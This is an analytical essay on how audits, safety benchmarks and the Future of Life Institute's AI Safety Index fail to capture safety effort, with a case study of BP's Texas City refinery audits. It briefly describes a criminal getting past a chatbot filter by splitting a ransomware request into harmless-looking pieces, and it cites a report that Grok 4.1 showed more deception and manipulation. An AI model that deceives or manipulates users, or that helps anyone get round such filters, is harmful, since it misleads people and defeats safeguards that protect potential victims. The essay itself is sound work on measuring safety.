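# Measuring Safety Effort That Audits and Benchmarks Miss

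## What counts as safety effort, and how a measure can miss it

Safety effort is what an organisation gives up to reduce harm: staff time, money, computing power, and the sales it loses when it delays or withholds a product. Examples include a hospital paying nurses to watch for patients who are getting worse, a refinery stopping production to replace a valve, and an AI company assigning researchers to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Regulators, insurers, investors and customers want to know how large the effort is and whether it works, but they can seldom observe it directly, so they rely on proxies such as an auditor's finding, a test score or a published grade.

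If bad proxies leave buyers unable to tell careful developers from less careful ones, being careful becomes a competitive disadvantage. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the market for the most advanced AI systems is prone to this kind of adverse selection, because careful developers pay for their safety work while less careful ones can make similar claims for less money.

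### From effort to outcome

The usual way to reason about this is the "results chain", which comes from foreign aid, where evaluators have long had to explain what a donor's money achieved. INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and Impact* (2015), a guide for aid organisations, illustrates the chain with a group that gives seeds to farmers. The seeds and the transport costs are inputs, the delivery trips are activities, and the seeds in the farmers' hands are an output. The farmers' planting and harvesting are outcomes, and a better standard of living is the hoped-for impact.

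A shorter chain is enough for safety. Effort supports activity, activity produces a safeguard, and the safeguard changes the safety outcome. A safeguard is a concrete protection such as a filter, an alarm or a monitoring system. The safety outcome is the harm that occurs, compared with the harm that would have occurred without the safeguard. Each link holds only under certain conditions, which the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management* calls assumptions. Good delivery rarely leads to change automatically, and INTRAC warns against tracking deliveries alone in the belief that it does.

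Alder, an invented AI company, sells a chatbot. In 2026 it sets out to stop criminals from using the chatbot to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Alder puts 30 engineers and $20 million into the job, sets aside computing power, and postpones its next model by two months. It plans to build a filter that checks each request and blocks the dangerous ones.

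A company can spend money on a safeguard that it never uses. Alder's engineers finish the filter, but the product managers leave it out of the release because it slows every reply by a second. The $20 million paid for real safety effort, even though the filter protected nobody.

People may also disagree about whether a given sum bought safety work at all. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes systems better at tasks in general. In this model, safety research is clearly a sacrifice because the computing power it uses neither serves customers nor advances the technology. But Gan also notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability, so any real figure depends on how work is labelled. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads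 a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported for Reuters in September 2026 that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had put about 6% of its research computing power into safety in a sample week. Anthropic had counted work that served both aims equally as capability research, and a different rule would have given a different figure. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model does, so the share cannot represent the whole effort.

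Now suppose that Alder does release the filter, and it blocks anyone who asks for ransomware outright but lets through a criminal who asks for the same program in five harmless-looking pieces. Human review can also be in place without working. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally checks an AI system's output but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge it. They point out that when reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be only a formality. Approval counts cannot distinguish the two cases, but planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, one of the indicators they propose, would at least help.

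Finally, the filter may work and leave almost no evidence. If a criminal asks for ransomware, gets a refusal and gives up, Alder's log contains one refused request. It looks the same as a refused request from a curious student, or from a second criminal who then used a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. The number of attacks this prevented depends on how many of those flaws attackers would have discovered, and how many the software's owners then repaired.

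### The harm that did not happen

Statisticians handle this with two quantities. Let Y(1) be the harm that occurs in a given year with the safeguard in place, and Y(0) the harm that occurs in the same year without it. The harm that the safeguard prevents is

$$Y(0) - Y(1).$$

Alder ran its filter in 2026, so Y(1) is on record. Suppose investigators traced four ransomware attacks to the chatbot that year. Y(0) is a counterfactual, the number of attacks there would have been without the filter, and it can't be observed because nobody can run 2026 again. If Y(0) was twelve, the filter prevented eight attacks. If it was four, the filter made no difference. If it was three, the filter led to one more attack, perhaps because staff trusted it and stopped reading suspicious conversations. The record shows four attacks in all three cases. Had Alder not used the filter, Y(0) would be on record and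 Y(1) would be unknown.

Any claim about prevented harm therefore needs a substitute for the missing number, and substitutes can mislead. Alder also had four attacks in 2025, before the filter, when it had a third as many users. Comparing the totals suggests that the filter had no effect, but at the 2025 rate per user one would expect twelve attacks. A rival with no filter has a chatbot too weak at programming to be useful to criminals, and it had only two attacks in 2026. Comparing Alder with this rival makes the filter look harmful. Both comparisons can be made honestly, but the first assumes that the number of users doesn't matter, the second assumes that the two chatbots are equally useful to criminals, and each estimate is only as good as its assumption.

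The difference Y(0) − Y(1) also measures results, which are a poor guide to effort. It can be zero after a year of expensive, honest work and large after a repair that took an afternoon.

### What audits, benchmarks and indexes observe

An audit is an outside examination of whether an organisation's stated controls exist and work. Brundage and colleagues divide it into verification, which confirms that a particular claim is true (for instance, that a filter runs on all traffic), and evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or an organisation (for instance, by trying to get past the filter). They also want auditors to have deep access to non-public information. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, instead distinguishes audits of the technology, which look at what a system produces for different inputs, from audits of the process, which look at how a company governs itself and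 manages quality.

With enough access, an auditor at Alder could follow the chain from the payroll to the working filter. The far end of the chain is harder to check, because the incident log the auditor can read records only Y(1). Mökander notes that safety audits generally depend on the cooperation of the company being examined. Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the models and the software around them.

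A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare systems. It measures only one part of the chain, the safeguard, and only as far as the safeguard shows in a model's answers. It does not measure staff time, money or delay. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes the typical score as a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because the designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts and then turn the model's answers into a number. In 79% of the benchmarks, that number is based mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail count.

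An example from Yu and colleagues shows how far a refusal rate can be from actual exposure. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm accounted for about 0.05% of queries and sexual content for about 5.9%. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that the model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. That gives roughly one unrefused query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. The paper gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs. The result measures exposure but not how much harm an answer does.

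A company index combines many indicators, such as published policies, test results and public commitments, into one grade for each company. Indexes cover more than benchmarks because graders can consider a company's policies and organisation as well as its models, but graders mostly lack an auditor's access. The AI Safety Index, for example, grades companies largely on what they disclose. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products. Such information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding. An index's graders would see Alder's policy document and perhaps a benchmark score, but they would probably not learn that the product managers had shelved the filter.

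### Five ways a measure goes wrong

**The effort is undisclosed.** Alder may keep quiet about how its filter works because a description would help criminals get around it. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers already withhold details of how people might misuse their systems to make weapons, for the same reason. Graders who work from public documents then give Alder no credit for the filter. This is disclosure bias, which arises when a measure counts only what an organisation chooses to reveal. It can also favour a company with a well-written policy that its staff ignore. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that governments could still collect some figures in confidence, such as how companies distribute their computing power, and perhaps publish industry totals.

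**The effort lies outside what the test covers.** Suppose Alder's best engineers work on stopping criminals who spread a request over a long conversation. In 68% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, the model answers single questions, so this work could not raise Alder's score on them. The gap is wider for dangers nobody has described yet. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test for known risks with predetermined triggers, and only two test for wholly unforeseen behaviour. A company whose only safety effort is training its model on the familiar kinds of question can score very well. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "evaluation deception" for cases where readers take a valid result on a narrow test as evidence of wider safety.

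A safety score can track something other than safety effort, and the most commonly suspected factor is capability. A more capable model may understand test questions better and so earn a higher safety score without any extra safety work. Capability can also lower the score. A model that knows enough chemistry to help with a weapon may score worse than one that doesn't, even if the less knowledgeable model's developers took no precautions.

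Popularity can have a similar effect. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from chatbots' replies to American teenagers in scenarios that involve a suicide attempt. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 fell short of a good reply equally often, 12.5% of the time, yet the estimated total harm was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's model, mainly because the calculation gives OpenAI's platform a 59% share of use and Anthropic's 3%. Per interaction, the estimate is lower for OpenAI's model. The total may well be the right number for a public health official, but as a measure of safety effort it would mostly reflect market share.

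An **unmodelled intervention** is an action that changes the measured result but is left out of the calculation that interprets it. If Alder's monitoring system flags an account, staff suspend it and no attack follows, a tally of alarms against attacks records a false alarm, even though the suspension may have prevented an attack. Hospital warning systems can look worse than they are for the same reason. Unmodelled interventions can also make a system look better than it is. If Alder's staff recognise the testers' accounts and block them by hand, the test results overstate how well the filter works.

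**The outcome is too rare to show a difference.** Suppose that without a filter Alder has a one-in-ten chance each year of a disastrous attack that shuts down a hospital network, and that the filter halves this chance. Over five years, Alder has a 77% chance of a clean record with the filter and a 59% chance without it. Five clean years are only about 1.3 times as likely with the filter, so they are very weak evidence that it works. To show with the customary 95% confidence that the yearly chance is no higher than one in twenty, Alder would need 59 years without an attack. A careless company can easily have a clean record for five years, and a careful one can have an attack in its first. Users tend not to allow for this. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how repeated good experiences can raise people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence warrants, while severe failures are too rare to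 correct it.

All five errors can hide real effort, but a blank entry in a safety index is still not evidence that a company is doing unseen work. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies run a serious safety programme, and that an index misses 30 of those programmes through secrecy or narrow tests. The 50 companies without a programme also come up blank, which makes 80 blank entries, and 30 of them, or 37.5%, belong to companies with a programme. A blank entry therefore lowers the chance that a company has a programme from 50% to 37.5%. If the index missed more programmes, a blank entry would lower the chance less, but it would not raise it above 50% unless companies with a programme came up blank more often than companies without one.

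The exception is a safeguard that itself lowers the score, as Alder's suspensions do to its record of alarms. In that case a bad score might accompany good work, but the evidence for the work has to come from showing separately that the suspensions happened and that attacks would otherwise have followed. Absence from a measure is never by itself evidence that effort exists. A company that says its best safety work does not appear in any index may be right, but a company with no such work can say the same thing just as easily, so the claim needs other support, such as payroll records or a filter that outsiders are free to attack.

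## The AI Safety Index: grades based on what companies disclose

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades leading AI developers on their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, publishes it twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, appeared in July. Most of its evidence comes from documents the companies chose to publish, so the Index is a useful case for studying how much disclosure bias can matter.

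### How the Institute produces the grades

The Summer edition covers Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The Institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a company runs to find out whether its models have dangerous abilities.
- Current harms (nine) combines benchmark scores with privacy, watermarking, safety incidents and military use.
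- Safety frameworks (four) covers the documents in which companies set out which dangers they will watch for and how they will respond.
- Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) is mostly about protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (ten) covers openness, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

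In April the staff also emailed each company a 35-question survey about things companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing rules, outside testing before release, and safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The staff put all this evidence on grading sheets and sent them to seven reviewers, a mix of machine-learning professors and governance specialists. Each reviewer gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. Reviewers had no fixed weights to follow within a domain, so one could give the most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties. The staff averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, and then averaged the six domain scores. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't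 see how far the reviewers disagreed.

### The grades

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade | Answered Winter survey | Answered Summer survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | yes | yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | no | yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | yes | yes |
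| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | no | no |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | yes | no |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | no | no |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | not graded | no |

The highest grade in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing. Existential safety was the weakest domain, where Anthropic and OpenAI had the top grade of D+ and six companies failed. The Future of Life Institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its score table gives a C. The table's grade fits the grading scale, because OpenAI scored below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The text also gives the highest existential safety grade as C-, rather than the table's D+.

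In both editions, every company that answered the survey finished above every company that did not. If answering had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of such a clean split would be 1 in 126 in Summer and 1 in 56 in Winter. The Summer split was narrow, with only 0.01 separating Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud. The pattern may arise because companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer, because the answers themselves raise the grades, or both.

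### What the reviewers cannot see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that because companies control what they disclose, it is often hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its staff also cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. They look instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks their models create. A company could double its spending on protecting its weights, a clear safety effort, and its grade might not change.

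The Institute cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It adds that a focus on documented practices may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

The grading scale makes the first of these problems worse. An F for risk assessment means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled," and the scale has no grade for "unknown". Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of its GLM-5 model before release. For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, the grading sheet records only that there was no public mention of such testing. All four companies received an F for risk assessment, although only Z.ai had said it had commissioned none.

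Survey answers can greatly raise a company's score for its whistleblowing policy. The staff rate each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items and enter a zero wherever they have no information. Google has not published its policy but described it in the survey and averaged 5.6, close to Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), which have published theirs. Without the survey, Google would have lost most of that credit, even though its employees already had these rules.

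Survey answers can also earn companies credit for measures they haven't finished. Meta's average rose from 2.2 in Winter, when it did not answer the survey, to 4.7 in Summer, when it did. Its score rose from 0 to 10 on one of the 29 points, protection for staff who report breaches of the company's safety framework. The same grading sheets describe Meta's protocol for reporting such breaches as still under development, so some of that score may be credit for a plan.

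### How much four missing answers can matter

Suppose an index grades Alder, the invented AI company, on ten equally weighted indicators, each from 0 to 4. Graders can score six from public documents, and those six average 2.0, for a total of 12 points. Outsiders know nothing about the other four. If the graders enter zeros for them, Alder's score is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. But Alder may have excellent undisclosed practices, and if all four deserved a 4, the score would be (12 + 16) ÷ 10 = 2.8. Alder's deserved score could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8.

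More generally, if the graders observe a share $p$ of the indicators and those average $m$, the true score lies between

$$pm \quad\text{and}\quad pm + 4(1-p).$$

The width of the range, 4(1 − p), depends only on how much is missing. These bounds are wide, but their main advantage is that they need no assumption about why Alder is silent.

So 1.2 is the lowest score compatible with the evidence, but it is a poor estimate unless we have reason to think the hidden practices are worthless. Leaving the blanks out gives 2.0, which is accurate only if Alder's hidden practices are as good as its visible ones. That is probably too generous, because companies tend to publish what makes them look good.

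How graders treat blanks can reverse a ranking. Birch, an invented rival to Alder, discloses all ten indicators and averages 1.5. Birch beats Alder if blanks count as zero and loses if graders ignore them. The bounds don't settle which company is better. Birch is better only if Alder's four hidden indicators average less than 0.75. If an auditor established that one of the four deserved a 3, Alder's range would shrink to between 1.5 and 2.7, so Alder would at worst tie with Birch.

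This description simplifies the Index's method. Reviewers grade each domain as a whole rather than adding up indicators, and they choose their own weights. They don't have to treat a blank as a zero, although the staff do when they score whistleblowing policies.

### Why xAI fell from fourth to seventh

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025 and covered eight companies. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, answered that edition's survey and came fourth. It did not answer the survey for the Summer edition, in which it came seventh.

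The 0.52-point drop in xAI's score needs explaining, but the change in rank makes it look bigger than it was. In Winter, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, and Meta's improvement would have pushed xAI down to fifth even if xAI had kept its old score.

Two companies changed whether they answered the survey between the editions. Meta started answering and gained 0.22 points, while xAI stopped and lost 0.52. The six companies that did the same thing both times lost 0.17 on average. Comparing the two companies with that average would imply a gain of 0.3 to 0.4 points from answering, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of answering from other causes. DeepSeek, which didn't answer either time, lost 0.55, slightly more than xAI did. Meta had also published a long safety report with its new model, Muse Spark, so its public record had changed along with its survey response.

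The grading sheets are more informative, but their evidence is mixed. xAI's silence clearly left the graders with less evidence about outside testing. In Winter, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had examined Grok 4 before broad use inside the company. It did not name them, but it reported that the longest access lasted more than five weeks and that the deepest access was to a version without safety training. The Summer entry for Grok 4.1 reads "Not specified in the system card," which leaves open whether xAI repeated the testing. Answering the survey is also one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so declining to answer counts against a company directly.

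xAI's whistleblowing score did not fall when the company gave no new answers for the Summer edition. The Future of Life Institute reused its Winter answers, and its average was 1.0 in both editions. Its governance grade still fell from a D to an F, probably because the Summer panel was harsher towards companies with thin records. Two reviewers had left the panel since Winter and one had joined. DeepSeek and Z.ai also fell from a D to an F in governance, even though both had scored zero for their whistleblowing policies in both editions and neither had any reported incidents. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 may have worried some reviewers, but it would not explain the other two companies' lower grades.

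Some of the evidence against xAI concerns its conduct and is independent of the survey. xAI's own document on Grok 4.1 reports more deception and manipulation than before, and contains no data on whether the model could automate AI research. The company's bug bounty explicitly excludes model behaviour and AI safety problems. Reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. This is the most serious of these safety concerns, but it could barely change the overall grade because xAI's score for current harms was already 0.57 in Winter. Even a drop to zero would have lowered the six-domain average by less than 0.1.

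The grades give a rough upper limit on how much xAI lost by not answering the survey. If the ten information-sharing indicators counted equally, getting no marks instead of full marks for the survey would lower a company's score by 0.4 in that domain and 0.07 overall. In risk assessment, xAI fell from 1.18 to a D-, which starts at 0.7, so it lost at most 0.48 there, or 0.08 overall. Adding both amounts back would raise xAI's overall score to 0.80, still seventh, behind Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. The survey also asks about safety frameworks and teams. If the missing answers also explained every point xAI could have lost in the safety-framework and existential-safety domains, its score would be about 0.95, enough for fifth place.

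Non-response could have lowered xAI's rank by as many as two places, but only under generous assumptions, and even then more than 0.2 points of the drop in its score would remain unexplained. The calculation could understate the effect, since a reviewer annoyed by the refusal was free to give it more weight.

### Should silence lose marks?

A company with good practices has more reason to publish them if withholding information lowers its grade, and outsiders learn more as a result. If missing information didn't affect the grade, a company could disclose its three best practices, hide the rest, and get an excellent grade.

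A company's silence may also be informative. Suppose four companies deserve safety grades of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and graders give each silent company the average of the grades that silent companies deserve. If all four stay silent, each gets 2.5, so the two best would get higher grades by publishing. The other two would then get 1.5 each, so the company that deserves a 2 would publish too. Only the weakest company would stay silent, and graders would correctly give it a 1.

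This argument works only if companies lose nothing by publishing, graders can check what companies publish, and companies care about the grade. None of these holds reliably for AI developers. Publishing the details of safeguards like Alder's filter can make them less effective, because they work better when criminals don't know how they work. The Future of Life Institute can't check companies' claims, so the company worth 1 might publish a document that looks like a 3. Some companies also care more about other audiences than about the grade. Chinese developers must meet binding national rules, which the Institute suggests may partly explain why they make so few voluntary commitments, so it gives its reviewers a summary of those rules.

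A company may also have reasons to avoid this particular survey. The Institute also campaigns, and in October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Another of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. A company can run a serious safety programme while rejecting the statement and declining to fill in the Institute's questionnaire.

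On balance, there is a good case for some penalty, because the Institute would probably learn much less without one. But a penalty can work as an incentive without being an accurate measurement. The Institute could keep the penalty and print a range beside each grade to show readers which low scores come from unfavorable evidence and which from missing evidence.

### Rating documents, and rating openness

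Two other projects have narrower aims, so their results are easier to interpret. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish, and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Its indicators cover how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for action, what protections it commits to, and who is responsible for oversight. The Future of Life Institute uses these indicators and SaferAI's evidence in the safety-framework domain of its AI Safety Index, but its reviewers assign the grades.

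A rater of published frameworks can read in full what it is rating, but the company may not act as the document says. Frameworks state intentions, which can change. According to the Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. SaferAI also cannot rate a company that keeps its framework private, even if its staff follow the framework closely.

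The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University first published in October 2023, is explicitly a measure of disclosure. The index is right to score a company zero for withholding a fact, because withholding any fact makes the company less transparent. Disclosure bias arises only when readers treat the score as a measure of safety effort. Z.ai, for example, was open about having commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5, but that openness is not evidence of safety effort.

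The AI Safety Index mixes the two kinds of measurement. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score, which is enough to decide the order in the middle of the table. The Winter edition printed numerical scores for every domain. If information sharing were excluded from them, Meta would have averaged 1.15 and xAI 0.97, and Meta would have come fourth instead of sixth.

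## Safety audits: Texas City and the new audits of AI companies

An auditor can read internal records that the graders of a public index never see, which removes much of the disclosure bias. But auditors might look in the wrong places, and the company might not act on what they find. BP repeatedly audited its oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, where managers reported the best injury rate in the site's history eight months before an explosion killed 15 people.

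The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which covers everything from the broken instruments to budget decisions by executives in London. At the Board's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, under former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's US refineries.

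### How the refinery exploded

On 23 March 2005 a crew restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. The tower's level gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled over the top into a pipe, the pressure rose, and three relief valves opened for six minutes.

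The valves emptied into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases. The drum was too small, and its stack opened straight to the air instead of leading to a flare that would burn off the fuel. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed another 15, all contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

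### A record injury rate

American employers must record most work injuries that need more than first aid. The "recordable injury rate" is the number of these injuries per 100 full-time workers each year, not counting deaths. In March 2004 a ruptured pipe caused a $30 million fire at BP's Texas City refinery, and in May a contractor fell to his death there. In July the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". In September hot water and steam killed two more workers.

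BP relied heavily on the injury rate. For 2003 and 2004, it was the only safety measure in the formula for staff bonuses, where safety counted for 10% and cost for 50%. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a senior BP safety executive said that the company's leaders had considered stepping in further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved.

The rate mostly reflects personal safety, the industry's term for preventing slips, falls and similar accidents that usually hurt one person. Preventing explosions is part of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. A refinery can get better at one while getting worse at the other, as Texas City apparently did. The Baker Panel obtained BP's counts of "loss of containment" incidents, in which material escapes from pipes or vessels. Texas City had 399 in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004.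 BP did not base any manager's bonus on these counts.

The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high rates, so it gave less attention to rare disasters. After the explosion, its inspectors found 301 violations of the most serious kind at the refinery. Inspectors search harder after a disaster, but they probably could have found most of these problems earlier.

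### How much of an injury count is luck

Injury counts have a second weakness, which would matter even if personal and process safety always moved together. Suppose that one site expects five recordable injuries a year and another, twice as safe, expects 2.5. If injuries happen independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which a site that expects $\lambda$ injuries has exactly $k$ of them with probability $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}/k!$. Let X be the safer site's count and Y the other's. The chance that the safer site looks no better is

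$$P(X \ge Y) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} P(X = k)\,P(Y \le k) \approx 0.23.$$

In about 23% of years, then, the safer site records at least as many injuries as the more dangerous one. The two sites tie in about 10% of years, and the safer one records more injuries in about 13%. Adding up five years of records reduces the 23% to between 2% and 3%, but companies pay bonuses every year, and a refinery can change a lot in five years. Real injury counts also vary more than this calculation assumes, because one accident can injure several people.

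Real injury records show the same problem. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell et al., 2020) analysed 17 years of records and attributed 96–98% of the variation in recordable injury rates to chance. It also found no discernible link between a company's injury rate and its deaths.

Injury counts are still useful, because a very large employer has enough injuries to show a real trend, and the people who slip and fall deserve protection too. But even after Texas City, people made the mistake of reading a low injury rate as evidence about explosions. In Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, Bill Hoyle, a retired investigations manager at the Board, recalled that the refinery's injury rate had been very low while its process safety programme was "in shambles". The same article quotes the president of the refiners' trade association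 as saying that refineries protect workers better than almost any other manufacturing industry, which could be true even if Hoyle is right.

### Other indicators have problems too

One remedy is to count events and conditions more directly linked to explosions, such as leaks, overdue inspections and near misses. BP counted some of these, but the Baker Panel found the figures hard to interpret.

BP's Toledo and Carson refineries counted overdue piping inspections in different units, so their totals can't be compared directly. At the end of 2005, Toledo reported 1,803 and Carson reported 362. Toledo was counting individual points where inspectors measure the thickness of a pipe, while Carson was counting whole piping systems, each with many such points. A third refinery, Whiting, tracked both, and its backlog was 250 systems or 51,870 points.

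Counts of near misses depend on people's willingness to report them. Cherry Point, which the panel thought had the most open culture of the five refineries, reported an average of 295 near misses a year, while Carson reported 36. The panel doubted that Cherry Point had so many more. If the panel was right, ranking refineries by fewest reported near misses would have put Carson ahead of Cherry Point because Carson's workers reported a smaller share of theirs.

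From 2000 to 2005, the Texas City refinery reported 14 major incidents but only five "high potential" incidents, those that could easily have become major accidents. Near misses should greatly outnumber major incidents, so staff were almost certainly failing to notice or report many near misses. The refinery's 2005 business plan listed unreported incidents as a safety risk and gave fear of the consequences as the reason they went unreported.

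### What BP's auditors found, and what they missed

BP's process safety auditors, who came from other BP sites, visited Texas City for a week in 2001 and again for a week in 2004. They covered every part of the process safety programme but did not check every part in every unit, and in neither audit did they make a finding specifically about the unit that exploded.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said the auditors looked mainly at management systems and did little to verify what people did, and BP's own investigators said much the same. Yet the Baker Panel reports that BP's process safety audit teams typically spent 60% to 70% of their time checking compliance in the field. The accounts may differ partly because fieldwork consisted largely of talking to operators, maintenance workers and inspectors, and an operator may not think to mention a habit that seems normal.

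One such habit was overfilling the tower. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, although the readings were in the refinery's computer records. An auditor who checked the records of a few startups would probably have seen the pattern. BP's investigators concluded that the audits appeared to ignore past incidents and times when equipment ran outside its limits.

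In other respects the auditors did well. In 2001 they warned that some operating procedures were out of date and did not match what workers did. In 2004 they reported that the refinery lacked engineering calculations for many relief valves, and that people had known this for about ten years. The unit that exploded a year later had the same kind of problem, which the refinery had not fixed. Nobody had completed the safety study of the unit's relief system, and the drum at the end of that system turned out to be too small.

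BP's refineries often failed to fix known problems. A 1998 audit of Texas City found that 44% of the actions from its hazard assessments were late, and the 2001 and 2004 audits also found overdue actions. The panel's consultants found that audits at four of the five refineries had repeated earlier findings. At Cherry Point, auditors in 2002 told the refinery to test the fire-fighting water systems in two units. The refinery marked the item complete without running the tests, and the next auditors wrote that it had closed the finding "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance".

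The Cherry Point example makes closure rates hard to trust. At Texas City, the share of process safety actions that staff closed on target fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager noted that the rate had been falling since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Staff may have fixed fewer problems once they were no longer paid to, but the bonus had also given them a reason to close items too early, so the 95% may have been too high.

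### The problem of hindsight

The Texas City refinery had many warnings before the explosion, and all of them look damning in hindsight. A 2002 internal study raised serious concerns about a major accident, citing more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. Consultants surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

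But investigators read these documents knowing that the refinery had exploded. *Is It Time, in the Process Industry, to Question the Limits of Audits?* (Le Coze and Dupré) lists this "retrospective fallacy" among the reasons experts still disagree about whether disasters in complex plants are preventable. Refineries that never explode may have similar warnings on file that no investigator reads.

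The Baker Panel also examined four refineries that had not suffered such a disaster. It found serious process safety weaknesses at all of them, including late repairs and tolerance of unsafe practices. Those weaknesses are dangerous, but they could not by themselves have shown anyone which refinery would explode. Leak counts distinguish Texas City better. Texas City had 607 leaks in 2004, while none of the other four refineries reached 100 in any year from 2002 to 2005. Some of that gap reflects size, because Texas City was a far larger and more complicated plant.

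*How Audits Fail According to Accident Investigations* (2024), by the workplace safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, collects investigators' statements from many accidents about what audits should have done differently. This is a good way to learn how audits go wrong, but it can't show how often they do, because an audit that prevents an accident never appears in an accident report.

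### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Rae and David Provan draw a distinction that helps to explain Texas City. Safety work is everything people do mainly for the sake of safety, such as training, meetings, inspections and investigations. The safety of work is how well people are protected from harm while they do their ordinary jobs. An organisation can do a lot of safety work without improving the safety of work. In the results chain, safety work is the activity that safety effort goes into, and it may or may not produce a safeguard.

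Under an expanded safety programme in 2004, staff at the Texas City refinery recorded 48,000 observations of how people behaved on the job. Some of these probably prevented injuries. But the programme did not usually examine process safety, so a faulty level gauge could go unrepaired despite all the observations.

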